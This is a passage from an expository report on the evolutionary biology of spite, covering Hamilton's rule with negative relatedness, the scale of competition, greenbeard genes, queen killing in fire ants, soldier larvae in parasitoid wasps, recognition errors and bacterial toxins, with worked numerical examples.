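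In these models, increasing the benefits of good behaviour can also favour spite. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, examines this result, which Forber and Smead published in 2014. In the pairwise game, a larger b means that harmers take away something more valuable, so the threshold b/c + 1 rises and harm is advantageous in larger populations than before.

*Social evolution under demographic stochasticity* (McLeod and Day, 2019) examines how chance births and deaths affect the evolution of harm that reduces the actor's own fitness little or not at all, and finds that the outcome also depends on the kind of damage. Chance changes a gene's frequency faster when the population is small or its members replace one another quickly, and populations spend most of their time at frequencies where such changes are slow. Harm that kills shrinks the population and speeds up replacement,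 so chance works against it. Harm that prevents births also shrinks the population but slows replacement, and if it slows replacement enough, chance favours the harmers. The harm in Smead and Forber's simulations prevents births.

Spite does not always endanger the population. Vickery and Brown (2009), in *Spite, egotism, population stability, and resource conservation*, model predators whose conflicts with each other leave them catching less prey. The prey becomes more abundant, which can stabilize both populations and even support more predators in the long run. This depends on the conflict not destroying any prey.

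Targeting changes the results far more than any of these details. Smead and Forber added a type that harms only individuals of other types. It took over in at least 89% of runs with b = 0.7 and costs of up to 0.05. A population made up entirely of this type has no victims, so it stays large and avoids the extinction that threatens random harmers. Takeover was much slower when the type had to arise by mutation. With a cost of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 200, it dominated 2.4% of populations after 10,000 generations and 62% after a million.

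Those runs assumed perfect recognition. Smead and Forber then replaced it with arbitrary signals that any type could send. Over 100,000 generations at a cost of 0.1, individuals that harmed only those with the other signal made up about 42% of the population on average, compared with 0.2% for those that harmed everyone.

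## Local competition and who gains from the harm

Harming rivals benefits a lineage only if its own members take up enough of what the victims lose. Otherwise, the actor has reduced its own fitness to help its other competitors. Their share depends on how common the lineage is among those competing for the vacated places, which can be very different from how common it is in the species.

### The threshold for clones

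Return to the population of two clones, in which the actor's lineage has a share p. One member gives up C offspring and destroys h offspring of the rival clone, so C + h places fall vacant. If the survivors fill them in proportion to their numbers, the lineage gets p(C + h) of them, and the act pays when

−C + p(C + h) > 0.

This rearranges to ph > (1 − p)C, or

h/C > (1 − p)/p.

Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold when R is −p/(1 − p). In a lineage with thousands of members, the actor itself regains almost nothing from the vacancies, so its lifetime loss is almost equal to C, its immediate loss.

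To increase its share, a lineage with a tenth of the population must destroy more than nine rival offspring for each one it gives up. Suppose 1,000 offspring compete and 100 of them belong to the lineage. Giving up one and destroying nine leaves it with 99 of 990, which is still a tenth. If the lineage has half the population (p = 0.5), it must destroy more than one rival for each offspring it gives up. At p = 0.9 the threshold falls to about 0.11, so the lineage could give up eight of its own offspring to destroy one rival and still slightly increase its share.

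All of this assumes that a victim's death frees a resource that another individual can use. In some social insects, workers kill male brood, to which they are less closely related than to their sisters. Lehmann and colleagues point out that this helps the workers' genes only if food limits the colony. If the colony is limited instead by how many eggs the queen lays, killing a male does not let another sister grow up.

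Harm also gains little where there is plenty of free space. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) let mixed colonies of yeast spread over fresh plates. Some cells secreted an enzyme that digests sugar for all the cells nearby, and the others used the sugar without making the enzyme. The secreting cells' share of the population fell when the two types were shaken together in liquid. On the plates, however, the types separated into sectors, and the secreting cells' sectors grew outwards faster and overtook their neighbours. A type that spent its resources on harm would presumably fall behind on the plates, since weakening others does not speed up the growth of its own sector. It could still spread if it happened to take over the whole expanding front, because the types behind it would then have difficulty catching up.

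### Local and global competition

Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, examine what happens when individuals interact in small groups but compete partly with the rest of the population. They use *a* for the fraction of an individual's competitors that come from its own group. When *a* is one, all competition takes place within the group, and when *a* is zero, individuals compete with the population as a whole and their neighbours matter no more than anyone else.

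This number affects help and harm in opposite ways. Suppose a group of ten includes five members of a clone that is very rare elsewhere, and each member of the group has ten offspring. One member of the clone then gives up one offspring to change how many the others have.

| Act | Clone's offspring | Group's offspring | Clone's share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Gives a clone-mate four more | 53 | 103 | 51.5% |
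| Gives the whole group four more, spread evenly | 51 | 103 | 49.5% |
| Destroys four of the rivals' offspring | 49 | 95 | 51.6% |

If the offspring compete across a very large population, a clone's success depends on how many offspring it has. Helping a clone-mate or the whole group increases that number, and harming rivals reduces it. If the group always fills the same number of places, the clone's success depends on its share of them. Harming rivals then benefits the clone about as much as helping a clone-mate does, and helping the whole group leaves the clone worse off.

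Hamilton suggested looking for altruism in populations whose members do not move far, because their neighbours would usually be kin. Gardner reports that simulations failed to confirm this. Peter Taylor showed why in 1992. In the standard models, relatives who stay together also compete with one another, which exactly cancels the advantage of helping them, whatever the rate of dispersal. The extra offspring of a helped neighbour crowd out other relatives. The same local competition favours harming non-relatives, because relatives are nearby to take their places.

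To see the effect on relatedness, let k be the fraction of the group that belongs to the actor's clone, counting the actor. If the clone is vanishingly rare outside the group, a fraction ak of all the actor's competitors are its clone-mates. Relatedness must average zero over those competitors, so for everyone else

R = −ak/(1 − ak).

When a tenth of the competition is local, a clone that makes up half its group has a relatedness (R) of only about −0.05 to the rest of the group. Hamilton concluded that spite can evolve only in tiny populations. Gardner and West accept his reasoning but apply it to the pool of competitors, which may contain only a few lineages even when the species is abundant.

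They also found that earlier models of spite had often assumed local competition without drawing attention to it. One concerns *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that insects inherit from their mothers. Infected males sterilise the uninfected females they mate with, but not infected females. In Steven Frank's model, population size is regulated within each group, so the offspring of a group's infected females fill the places left by the sterilised ones. If the places were open to the whole population, most would go to the offspring of hosts in other groups.

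The scale of competition can differ between the sexes. Male fig wasps compete only with the few males in their own fig, but the mated females fly off and compete for new figs with females from elsewhere. A female that killed another female before leaving would barely change the competition she would face.

### When some of the benefit leaves the group

Gardner and West's formula treats the clone as negligible outside its group. The following teaching example, which is not their model, drops that assumption. Let a fraction a of the freed resources stay in the group, where the lineage has a share p, and let the rest go to a wider population, where it has a share P. The lineage then takes up a fraction

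s = ap + (1 − a)P

of whatever its victims lose. This effective share replaces p in the threshold, so harm pays when h/C exceeds (1 − s)/s.

The table gives the harm needed for each offspring given up when the lineage makes up half of its own group.

| Fraction staying local (a) | Lineage absent elsewhere (P = 0) | P = 0.1 | P = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 6.1 | 0.47 |
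| 0 | Never pays | 9 | 0.43 |

When P is zero, s equals ap, and −s/(1 − s) is Gardner and West's formula with p in place of k. In that case, harm becomes harder to justify as competition widens. In the last column, harm becomes easier to justify as competition widens, because the lineage is more common outside the group than inside it and so gains more when the benefits spread. Local competition favours harm only if the lineage is locally over-represented.

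The model in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) leads to the same conclusion. Each patch is founded by two bacterial cells, which either make a toxin or are sensitive to it. Averaging the teaching rule over the mixed and unmixed patches gives the paper's condition for toxin producers to spread when making the toxin reduces their fitness only slightly. If competition is entirely global, they spread once their share of the whole population exceeds the ratio of the fitness they lose by making the toxin to the fitness a sensitive strain loses from it. If the sensitive strain loses ten times as much, the producers need more than 10%, and local competition helps them only while they make up less than 55%.

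Gardner and West wrote that spite cannot be favoured under global competition. This is true of the rare types they were considering, but not of a type that is already common everywhere.

The teaching example holds the shares fixed while the lineage loses and gains from harming, so it describes the value of one more harmful act, not the whole course of a conflict. Gardner and West give a similar warning about their own equations, which assume that families are equally common and that the effects of harm add up. The costs and benefits in their version of Hamilton's rule are the marginal effects of a slight increase in harming, and they can change as harming increases.

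### Hamiltonian and Wilsonian spite

In Hamilton's account, spite spreads because the victims are negatively related to the actor. The American biologist E. O. Wilson found negative relatedness implausible and proposed in 1975 that spite could spread if it "causes a relative to prosper to a compensatory degree". Biologists later called the two versions Hamiltonian and Wilsonian spite.

Gardner and West separate them with a version of Hamilton's rule for three parties:

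R₁B + R₂D > C.

B is the negative effect on the victim, and R₁ is the victim's relatedness to the actor. D is any direct benefit to a third party, whose relatedness to the actor is R₂. Spite is Hamiltonian when R₁ is negative. It is Wilsonian when D and R₂ are positive, whether or not R₁ is negative, so an act can be both.

How an example is classified depends on the reference population. Foster and colleagues classed both worker policing and the killing of male brood as Wilsonian, because the workers' closer relatives receive the food. R₁ is negative for both kinds of victim when measured within the colony, so Gardner and West class both behaviours as at least partly Hamiltonian.

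Lehmann and colleagues argue that these are two descriptions of one process. They start from the rule that effects on fitness add up to zero, which they show also holds when population size fluctuates around a steady pattern. If an act reduces the actor's fitness and the total fitness of its less similar competitors, the more similar competitors must gain the total amount lost.

Suppose a harmful act leaves the actor with one fewer surviving offspring. The actor's siblings gain three in total, and the unrelated members of the population lose two on balance, once the gains of those who were not attacked are counted. Q is one-half for the siblings and zero for the unrelated members.

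- Wilson's description follows the siblings. Measured against the unrelated members, their R is (½ − 0)/(1 − 0), or ½. Half of three is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of one.
- Hamilton's description follows the unrelated members. Measured against the siblings, their R is (0 − ½)/(1 − ½), or −1. Multiplying this by a loss of two gives +2, which also exceeds the cost.

The surpluses differ in size, at 0.5 and 1, but always have the same sign. If the siblings gained only two and the others lost only one, both surpluses would be zero.

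If "Wilsonian" is reserved for acts that also help relatives directly, as in Gardner and West's use of D, a real difference remains. Lehmann and colleagues agree that such acts exist and expect them to evolve more easily than pure harm, because relatives gain both from the direct help and from weaker competition. But Lehmann and colleagues reject treating the gain from weaker competition as a separate evolutionary force.

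Krupp objects that merging altruism and spite in this way loses the useful prediction that help evolves more readily when competition is global and targeted harm when it is local. The objection is sound, but it does not refute the algebra, because once an act's effects on everybody are known, it makes no difference which group one follows. Working out those effects, however, requires knowing whether the act fed or poisoned someone and how far the consequences spread. Lehmann and colleagues themselves recommend distinguishing traits that promote a lineage by increasing reproduction from traits that do so by reducing competition.

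Whether an act is called selfish or spiteful also depends on who counts as the actor. Some bacteria burst when they release a toxin, which Gardner describes as arguably selfish for the clone but certainly spiteful for the cell that dies. Lehmann and colleagues count the survivors left by the parent. In a version of their migration model where the young attack everyone except their siblings, the trait spreads only where it increases that number, so they call it selfish. In this report, the actor is the individual that performs the act, so the bursting cell is spiteful.

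Robert Boyd raised another objection in 1982. He suggested that local competition should make spite rarer, because an actor that harms a rival benefits from the reduced competition, which makes the harm selfish. Gardner and West replied that their R already includes this benefit. R is therefore enough to predict whether the trait spreads, but classifying the trait as selfish or spiteful requires crediting the actor with its own share of the benefit, as Patel and colleagues do. This share is negligible for one cell in a clone of millions, but it may decide the classification for one of five male wasps in a fig.

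### Why rare harmers struggle

The threshold can be turned round to give the share a lineage needs before harming pays:

p > C/(C + h).

A lineage that destroys four rival offspring for each one of its own it gives up increases its share of the competitors only if that share is already more than a fifth. Below a fifth, each attack reduces its share. In both cases, the change in share makes the effect of the next attack larger. The behaviour can therefore die out when it is new but be hard to displace once it is established.

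Altruists that recognise one another do not face this barrier. *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior* considers individuals that help only others of their own type, in a large population that mixes at random. With perfect recognition, they can invade as long as the help adds more to the recipient's fitness than it takes from the helper's. Two carriers have an R of one however rare they are, so the first pair to meet gains. By contrast, when the first harmers attack a rival, nearly all of the benefit goes to other non-carriers.

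Punishment has the same problem if it works by harming those who do not cooperate. Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012), in *Spite versus cheats*, modelled bacteria that contribute to a shared resource and poison competitors that do not. In structured populations, selection could favour punishers over non-punishing cooperators once punishers were at intermediate or high frequencies, but punishers could not invade when rare.

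Local competition makes it easier for a rare gene for spite to spread, because what matters is the gene's share among local competitors. A gene carried by one individual in a million may be carried by one of a group's two founders, and if competition stays within that group, its share there is one-half. Gardner and West note that when few individuals compete locally, sampling error alone can raise a gene above the share it needs in some places while it remains extremely rare overall. A mutant that first appears in a large, well-mixed group lacks this advantage. Its spite is not favored until chance or some other advantage makes it common, or until it can harm others with very little loss to its own reproduction. If it destroys a thousand offspring for each one of its own that it gives up, a share of 0.1% is enough.

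### When the victims run out

The threshold of 0.11 for a lineage with nine-tenths of the population is harder to meet than it looks, because it applies to harm actually done, and a poison released into the surroundings reaches fewer susceptible individuals as the lineage that makes it becomes more common.

Suppose each release reduces the releaser's offspring by one and would destroy ten of its neighbours' offspring if every neighbour were susceptible. If an immune lineage makes up a share p of its group, the harm is 10(1 − p). The next table gives the lineage's net gain under the teaching rule, again assuming the lineage is absent from the wider population.

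| Share of the group (p) | Rival offspring destroyed | Net gain, all competition local | Net gain, half of it local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

Releasing the poison benefits the lineage most at intermediate shares in both cases. At p = 0.9, the cases differ in how much of its own loss the lineage recovers. When all competition is local, it refills nine-tenths of any place it gives up, so even a small amount of damage to rivals is worthwhile. When half of each vacancy goes to outsiders, it refills less than half, and there are too few victims to make up the rest.

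Gardner's thesis reports the same dome shape in a model of toxin production by bacteria. When competition is partly local and partly global, cells should make no toxin if their clone is either a negligible part of the group or the whole group. In the numerical example with two equally common clones, the formulas give about 1.4% of a cell's resources invested in toxin when half of the competition is local, and about 2.3% when 60% is local. These percentages depend on the growth curves chosen for the example, but the dome shape does not.

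The frequency at which harm is most favored can shift if the lineage has other social traits. In *Spite versus cheats*, the harmful lineage also makes a shared resource that its victims use without contributing. Selection then favors harm at higher frequencies of that lineage than it would without the resource. A group with many contributors grows quickly, so making a fixed amount of toxin slows its growth by a smaller proportion. An organism that could detect its rivals could simply stop making toxin when none were left.

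### Gaining without paying

Patel and colleagues compare harm to a public good, because everyone who escapes the harm benefits from the reduced competition. The gains can easily go to a lineage that took no part in causing it.

Suppose a harming lineage has 20% of a population, while its victims and an uninvolved third lineage have 40% each. One member of the harming lineage gives up an offspring and destroys ten of the victims'. Of the 11 vacated places, the harming lineage fills 2.2, for a net gain of 1.2. The third lineage fills 4.4 without giving up any offspring, and gains nearly twice as much relative to its size as the lineage that did the harm. If the attack had destroyed only three offspring, the harming lineage would have lost 0.2 places and the third lineage would still have gained 1.6.

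A lineage can thus strengthen one rival by weakening another. Attacking all outsiders equally would leave no unharmed rival to benefit, but this requires a weapon that works against all of them, since any resistant lineage would gain from the harm to the others.

The same problem arises among relatives. A mutant may stop harming rivals but keep the mark or immunity that protects it from attack. It no longer belongs to the lineage with respect to this trait, but it still benefits from the harm its former clone-mates do.

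A hypothetical group of 100 contains 40 harmers, 10 free-riders and 50 rivals. Each would normally have ten offspring, and 100 offspring survive in total. Each harmer gives up one of its own offspring and destroys four of the rivals'. The survivors then include, on average, 45 harmers, 12.5 free-riders and 42.5 rivals. Both protected types have increased relative to the rivals, but the free-riders have grown by 25% and the harmers by only 12.5%. If this continues, the free-riders replace the harmers, and the rivals stop declining.

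Whether that happens depends on how new groups form, because free-riders gain only in groups that also contain harmers. If each group starts with one founder from each side, and each founder has 50 living descendants when the attacks begin, harmers grow from half of the group to 60% in one generation, while free-riders facing the same rivals stay at half.

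## Recognising rivals: greenbeards, fire ants and wasp soldiers

In the earlier group of five, the gene for costly attacks spread when the attacker targeted a non-carrier and became rarer when the attacker chose its victim at random. Spite therefore depends on kin discrimination, which can use several kinds of cue.

### Ways of telling kin from rivals

The simplest cue to relatedness is a shared upbringing. An animal that spares whoever grew up beside it will mostly spare relatives, without any information about their genes. The cue fails when unrelated animals grow up together or relatives grow up apart.

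An animal using genetic markers instead compares an inherited feature, such as smell, with its own and treats a match as a sign of kinship. Dawkins called this the armpit effect. The gene for the smell need not be near the gene for the behaviour, because close relatives tend to share both.

Recognition cues can reflect both genes and environment. *Male relatedness and familiarity are required to modulate male-induced harm to females* reports that male fruit flies adjust the harm they do to females only if the males are both related and familiar to each other. One possible cue is a set of waxy chemicals on the body surface, which depend partly on the fly's genes and partly on its gut bacteria. These bacteria come from the fly's mother and change with its diet.

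Harm based on markers tends to reduce the marker diversity it depends on. If animals attack anyone whose mark differs from their own, bearers of a common mark meet fewer attackers, so that mark spreads until everyone has it and it no longer distinguishes anyone. Genes for resisting parasites might escape this, because parasites can keep them diverse for other reasons. However, the model in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition* suggests that when such genes are used as marks, social interactions still favour the common ones, which can reduce diversity and leave the population more vulnerable to infection.

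A greenbeard is a gene, or a set of tightly linked genes, that produces a recognisable mark and makes its carriers treat others differently depending on whether they have the mark. It does not depend on kinship. Hamilton imagined the first example in 1964, and Dawkins gave it its name by picturing the mark as a green beard.

### Helping carriers and harming non-carriers

Dawkins's greenbeard gene makes its bearer help other carriers. Gardner and West point out that a greenbeard can also make its bearer harm non-carriers. In either case, the bearer may check others for the mark before acting, or it may act in every encounter in a way that helps only carriers or harms only non-carriers. For example, some bacteria release a toxin without checking their neighbours, and it spares cells that have the linked immunity gene.

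The table gives the benefit or harm that each act must cause per unit of cost to the actor, in a large mixed population where a fraction p carries the greenbeard.

| Greenbeard | Must exceed | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only carriers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries to help everyone, but only carriers benefit | 1/p | 10 | 1.1 |
| Harms only non-carriers | (1 − p)/p | 9 | 0.11 |
| Tries to harm everyone, but carriers are immune | 1/p | 10 | 1.1 |

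The third row is the clone threshold from the previous section. Checking the other individual first makes little difference to a rare harmer, since nearly everyone it meets is a non-carrier. A common harmer that doesn't check wastes most of its effort on fellow carriers, so its threshold is ten times higher.

Only the greenbeard in the first row can spread from rarity in a mixed population. Dividing the population into groups helps the others spread. For large groups that exchange few migrants, Gardner and West find that a new greenbeard harming only non-carriers spreads if the harm exceeds 1 + 2M times the actor's own fitness loss, where M is the average number of migrants a group receives each generation. With one migrant per generation, the harm must exceed three times that loss.

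A successful harming greenbeard is hard to observe because once every individual carries it, none are left to attack. Biologists can see the behaviour only if something keeps non-carriers in the population.

### Queen killing in fire ants

The red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, has a gene variant with a lethal side effect. Some colonies have one queen and others have many. Keller and Ross (1998), in *Selfish genes*, studied many-queen colonies from northern Georgia in the United States, where a gene called Gp-9 has two variants, B and b. Every egg-laying queen in these colonies has one copy of each. Females with two copies of b die young, and the workers kill queens with two copies of B.

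Keller and Ross removed young queens from 37 colonies and kept each one for three days with a few hundred workers and brood but no other queens, to start her reproductive development. They then returned her to her own colony and recorded any attacks for five minutes, without knowing her genotype. Workers attacked 61% of the 90 BB queens aged seven to ten days, and 91% of the 11 that were a few days older and closer to laying eggs. They attacked none of the 602 Bb queens and none of the 16 bb queens. In a separate test, nobody stopped the attacks, and all 50 attacked queens died within 15 minutes.

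Most of the attackers carried b. Of 235 workers collected from around attacked queens, 79% had at least one copy, compared with 66% of the 235 collected near Bb queens in the same colonies. The real difference may be larger, because attackers form a tight ball around the queen and the samples must have included bystanders. Carriers are not simply more aggressive, since when Keller and Ross put ants of another species into the nests, carriers were no more common among the attackers than among workers in general.

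The workers seem to tell BB queens from Bb queens by smell. Keller and Ross rubbed ten workers against BB queens and ten against Bb queens, then put them back among their nestmates. The nestmates killed four of the workers rubbed against BB queens and none of those rubbed against Bb queens.

The BB queens are the victims, and the surviving Bb queens gain. A colony's output depends mostly on how many workers it has, not on how many queens, so the survivors' offspring use the resources that a dead queen's offspring would have used. Foster and colleagues treat the b variant as the actor, and on that basis R can be estimated from the younger group of queens, which contained 90 BB, 275 Bb and five bb. The b variant made up 285 of their 740 gene copies, or about 39%, so R to a BB queen is −0.39/0.61, or roughly −0.6. If every BB queen dies, and the bb queens die of their own defect, only Bb queens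 remain and the share of b rises to exactly half. It can't go higher among the egg-layers, because a queen with two copies of b doesn't survive to lay.

The workers that kill queens are sterile anyway, so they lose no offspring by attacking. The killing is therefore spite under the definition of Foster and colleagues, which does not require the attacker to lose anything, but not under the stricter definition, which does.

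### What later genetics changed

Keller and Ross could not tell whether Gp-9 caused the killing or was only linked to the genes that did. Linkage now looks much more likely. Fire ants have a supergene, a block of about 600 genes that they inherit together because its two versions, SB and Sb, rarely exchange parts (Dang, Cohanim and colleagues, 2019, *Has gene expression neofunctionalization in the fire ant antennae contributed to queen discrimination behavior?*). Gp-9 is a marker for these versions. *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* argues against the idea that workers use the gene's protein to smell the difference. *Fire ant social chromosomes* instead examines a family of odorant-binding proteins whose genes differ between the two versions.

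A supergene still fits the definition of a greenbeard, which allows for several linked genes. A larger difficulty for the greenbeard explanation is that, according to Dang and colleagues, workers in many-queen colonies kill SB/SB (BB) queens whether or not the workers carry Sb. The 1998 results are consistent with this, since 50 of the 235 workers around the attacked queens were BB. A BB worker that helps to kill a BB queen destroys copies of its own variant, so a greenbeard in that worker cannot explain the killing.

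The explanation may lie with its nestmates. *Genome-Wide Expression Patterns and the Genetic Architecture of a Fundamental Social Trait* discusses how the genes of other colony members can alter an ant's behaviour by changing its social surroundings. In single-queen colonies, where no ant carries Sb, workers reject every additional queen regardless of her genotype. Carriers could therefore affect how the BB workers around them respond to queens, though exactly how is unknown.

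Sb also has other effects that could help it persist. *Developmental bias of body size and caste by the fire ant social supergene* finds that carriers are already over-represented among large workers and young queens as pupae, before any queen killing. Sb's survival is therefore weak evidence that the killing sustains it. The killing does remove rivals of Sb, but the fire ant is no longer a clear example of one gene that makes its carriers attack all ants without it.

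### Soldiers inside a caterpillar

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs in the eggs of moths. Each wasp egg divides into a clone of a thousand or more embryos, which grow inside the caterpillar. Most become ordinary larvae that eat the caterpillar and turn into adult wasps. A few dozen in a female clone instead become soldiers, which have large jaws, cannot reproduce, and die once their siblings have consumed the host. Soldiers attack other species of parasite in the caterpillar, and also other clones of their own species.

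In 2004 a team from the universities of Georgia and Nottingham tested whether soldiers attack according to kinship or food scarcity. They injected a second mass of embryos, stained with fluorescent dye, into caterpillars that already held a female clone. A day later they dissected the caterpillars and looked for soldiers with dye in their guts. In a second experiment they starved some of the caterpillars for 48 hours first. This nearly halved the hosts' maximum weight and cut the number of adult wasps a resident clone produced from about 1,200 to 485.

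The table shows the percentage of caterpillars in which at least one soldier had eaten some of the injected tissue.

| Injected tissue | First experiment | Second, fed hosts | Second, starved hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sisters of the resident clone | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Brothers | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Unrelated females, same region | 68 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unrelated females, distant region | 76 | 76 | 80 |
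| Unrelated males, distant region | 77 | 77 | 76 |
| Caterpillar tissue (control) | 7 | Not tested | Not tested |

Attacks followed kinship closely and hardly changed with hunger. This is compatible with local competition being important, because starvation changed the intensity of the competition but not its scale. Whether or not they were starved, the larvae were competing with others in the same caterpillar.

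The soldiers apparently recognise kin by the membrane around each larva. Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007), in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*, report that attacks depended on relatedness when the membrane was present or transplanted, but not after researchers removed it. The membrane also protects the larva from the caterpillar's immune system, so selection by hosts may help keep this marker diverse.

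A later experiment, by a team that included three of the 2004 researchers, found the opposite pattern, with soldiers attacking closer relatives more often. In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) placed single soldiers in dishes with embryos of the opposite sex and watched each pair for an hour. Half of the 244 pairs came from matings within one strain. In the other half, the female clone's father came from a different strain, which made the two clones less closely related.

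Dunn and colleagues suggest that their soldiers, which emerged late in development, may specialise in fighting other species and be poor judges of kin. That can't fully explain their results, because in the 2004 team's dish test, soldiers from caterpillars of the same stage attacked unrelated clones far more than sisters. However, the 2004 comparison ranged from full sisters to strangers, whereas every pair in 2014 was equivalent to a brother and sister, and only the father's strain varied. Soldiers may reliably tell strangers from sisters but respond unpredictably to finer differences.

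### Is a sterile soldier spiteful or altruistic?

A wasp gives up reproduction by developing into a soldier. Its later attacks do not reduce its number of offspring any further, so the act to classify is becoming a soldier. Unlike a fire ant worker, a soldier has clone-mates that grow into fertile adults, so it loses offspring it could otherwise have had. The harm it does cannot be selfish, since it has no offspring to benefit from the reduced competition.

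Gardner and colleagues model a caterpillar that holds one female clone and one male clone. The same condition can be written as spite or as altruism, as with the siblings in the previous section. Suppose the wasps are outbred, the two sexes survive in equal numbers, and the wasps compete only inside the host. If a clone-sister's survival counts as 1 to a female, then a brother's counts as ¼ and the average hostmate's as ⅝. One female becomes a soldier and kills three brothers, which frees four places, including her own.

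- With everyone counted separately, the losses are worth 1 + ¾, or 1.75. Four average hostmates are worth 2.5, so the trait spreads.
- Measured against the average hostmate, a brother's R is (¼ − ⅝)/(1 − ⅝), or −1. Three brothers lost therefore count as +3 against a cost of one, which is spite.
- Measured against a brother, the average hostmate's R is (⅝ − ¼)/(1 − ¼), or ½. Four places gained count as 2 against a cost of one, which is altruism.

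All three versions break even when the soldier kills one brother. Gardner and colleagues call the choice semantic, but they find spite more natural, partly because the recipient in the formula is then the larva that gets bitten. Spite seems the right word for attacks on brothers, since the sisters gain only because food is left over. The same soldier can also kill parasites of other species, and altruism is the better word for that because it defends its siblings directly.

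Researchers still disagree about how much soldiers contribute to defence and how much they skew the sex ratio. The model predicts mostly male soldiers if they mainly defend and mostly female soldiers if they mainly skew the sex ratio. In the wasps that Gardner and colleagues consider, soldiers are mostly or entirely female, and as few as 10% of the adults emerging from a mixed brood may be male. But *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* shows that the division of labour differs between populations.

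The killing may involve little conflict. When siblings mate, a few males can fertilise all of their sisters, and any further males only use up food. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male larvae* calculates that both sexes do best when roughly 94–98% of the males in a mixed brood die. A killed male loses any offspring of his own, but his surviving clone-mates more than make up for this by passing on the same genes. In Gardner and colleagues' model, the interests of brothers and sisters diverge once some wasps disperse before mating.

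### The price of mistakes

Suppose a lineage with a share p of a mixed population attacks its rivals, but a fraction e of the harm falls on its own members. The victims' average similarity to the actor is then e instead of zero, and

R = (e − p)/(1 − p).

The lineage gives up C offspring, loses another eh to its own attacks, and takes p(C + h) of the vacated places. Harm therefore pays when

h/C > (1 − p)/(p − e).

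| Share of harm hitting own lineage (e) | Harm needed per offspring given up, p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | Never pays | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | Never pays | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | Never pays | Never pays | 0.25 |

Random attacks hit the actor's own lineage in proportion to its share of the population, so e equals p, R is zero and spite gives no advantage. A lineage that makes up a tenth of the population has little room for error, because its threshold doubles when just one attack in twenty hits its own members.

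A common lineage can tolerate a larger e, but it also tends to have a larger e because it meets its own members more often. Suppose an individual attacks every rival it meets and mistakes one clone-mate in ten for a rival. At p = 0.1, only about 1% of its attacks hit its own lineage, and the threshold rises from 9 to about 10. At p = 0.9, nearly half of its attacks do, and the threshold doubles to 0.23. Mistakenly sparing a rival does less damage, because it wastes an opportunity but doesn't destroy any carriers.

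A similar error does serious harm in house mice. Some males carry one copy of the *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes that poisons all of the male's developing sperm and rescues those that carry *t*. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* (Winkler and Lindholm, 2022) compared sperm from 34 such males with sperm from 46 normal ones. The fastest quarter of the carriers' sperm swam more slowly and less straight than the fastest quarter from normal males. The carriers' fastest sperm should be mainly rescued cells, so the rescue is evidently incomplete.

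This matters little when a female mates only with a carrier. The rival sperm are in worse condition, so about 90% of the young inherit *t*. When she also mates with a normal male, the carrier fathers only 13% or 24% of the young, according to two earlier studies that Winkler and Lindholm cite. Even if all of those inherited *t*, it would reach at most 24% of the young, compared with 25% for an ordinary gene variant.

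### False marks and broken links

Gardner and West call an individual that has the mark but not the harming behaviour a "falsebeard". Falsebeards include the free-riders of the previous section, and selection favours them over true carriers at every frequency. They can arise when a mutation disables the behaviour, or when recombination, the exchange of genes between paired chromosomes, separates the gene for the behaviour from the gene for the mark. A gene elsewhere in the genome that suppresses the behaviour would have the same effect, and selection would favour it too.

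Falsebeards weaken spite even if no attack ever hits a carrier. Suppose 60% of a population has the mark and harmers attack only the remaining 40%. If everyone with the mark is a true carrier, harmers' relatedness to their victims (R) is −1.5, and selection favours harm once it destroys two-thirds of an offspring for each one the harmer gives up. If half of the marked individuals are falsebeards, true carriers make up only 30% of the population. R is then −0.43 and the threshold rises to 2.3 offspring, because falsebeards take half of the places that would otherwise go to carriers.

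A carrier with the wrong mark can itself be attacked. Keller and Ross noticed that nestmates attacked some of the workers that had been attacking BB queens, presumably because the queen's smell had rubbed off on them. Most of those workers were probably carriers of b.

A harming greenbeard lasts longer if something physically prevents the mark and the behaviour from separating. In fire ants, SB and Sb rarely exchange genetic material, which keeps hundreds of genes together. Gardner and West expect most greenbeards to be found in microbes, where the path from gene to behaviour is short. They doubt that greenbeards matter in humans, and object to models of human cooperation in which everyone who cooperates also punishes those who don't. In these models cooperation is the mark and punishment is the harm, so the argument fails if someone can cooperate without punishing.

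## Tests with bacterial toxins

Bacteria are the living things most like the competing clones in the earlier examples. A single cell can divide into billions of near-identical copies, and many strains release toxins called bacteriocins, which mostly kill other strains of the same species. According to Gardner, some bacteriocins make holes in the victim's membrane, some break up its genetic material, and some block its enzymes. *Escherichia coli* alone has at least 25 kinds, and different populations make different combinations.

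Making a bacteriocin takes resources that could have gone into growth, and in *E. coli* and many similar bacteria a cell has to burst to release it. The linked immunity gene protects the producer's clone-mates by making a product that disables the toxin. Usually only a few cells in a population release toxin at once, so the rest can grow into the space the toxin clears. Bacteria also suit experiments because researchers can set a strain's share of the competitors by choosing how many cells of each strain to put in a tube.

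### Why toxin production should peak at intermediate relatedness

The main prediction comes from a model that Gardner, West and the biologist Angus Buckling published in 2004. In the model, a strain's fitness is its growth rate divided by the average growth rate of its competitors. Making toxin lowers both rates, so it raises the strain's fitness only if it slows the competitors enough.

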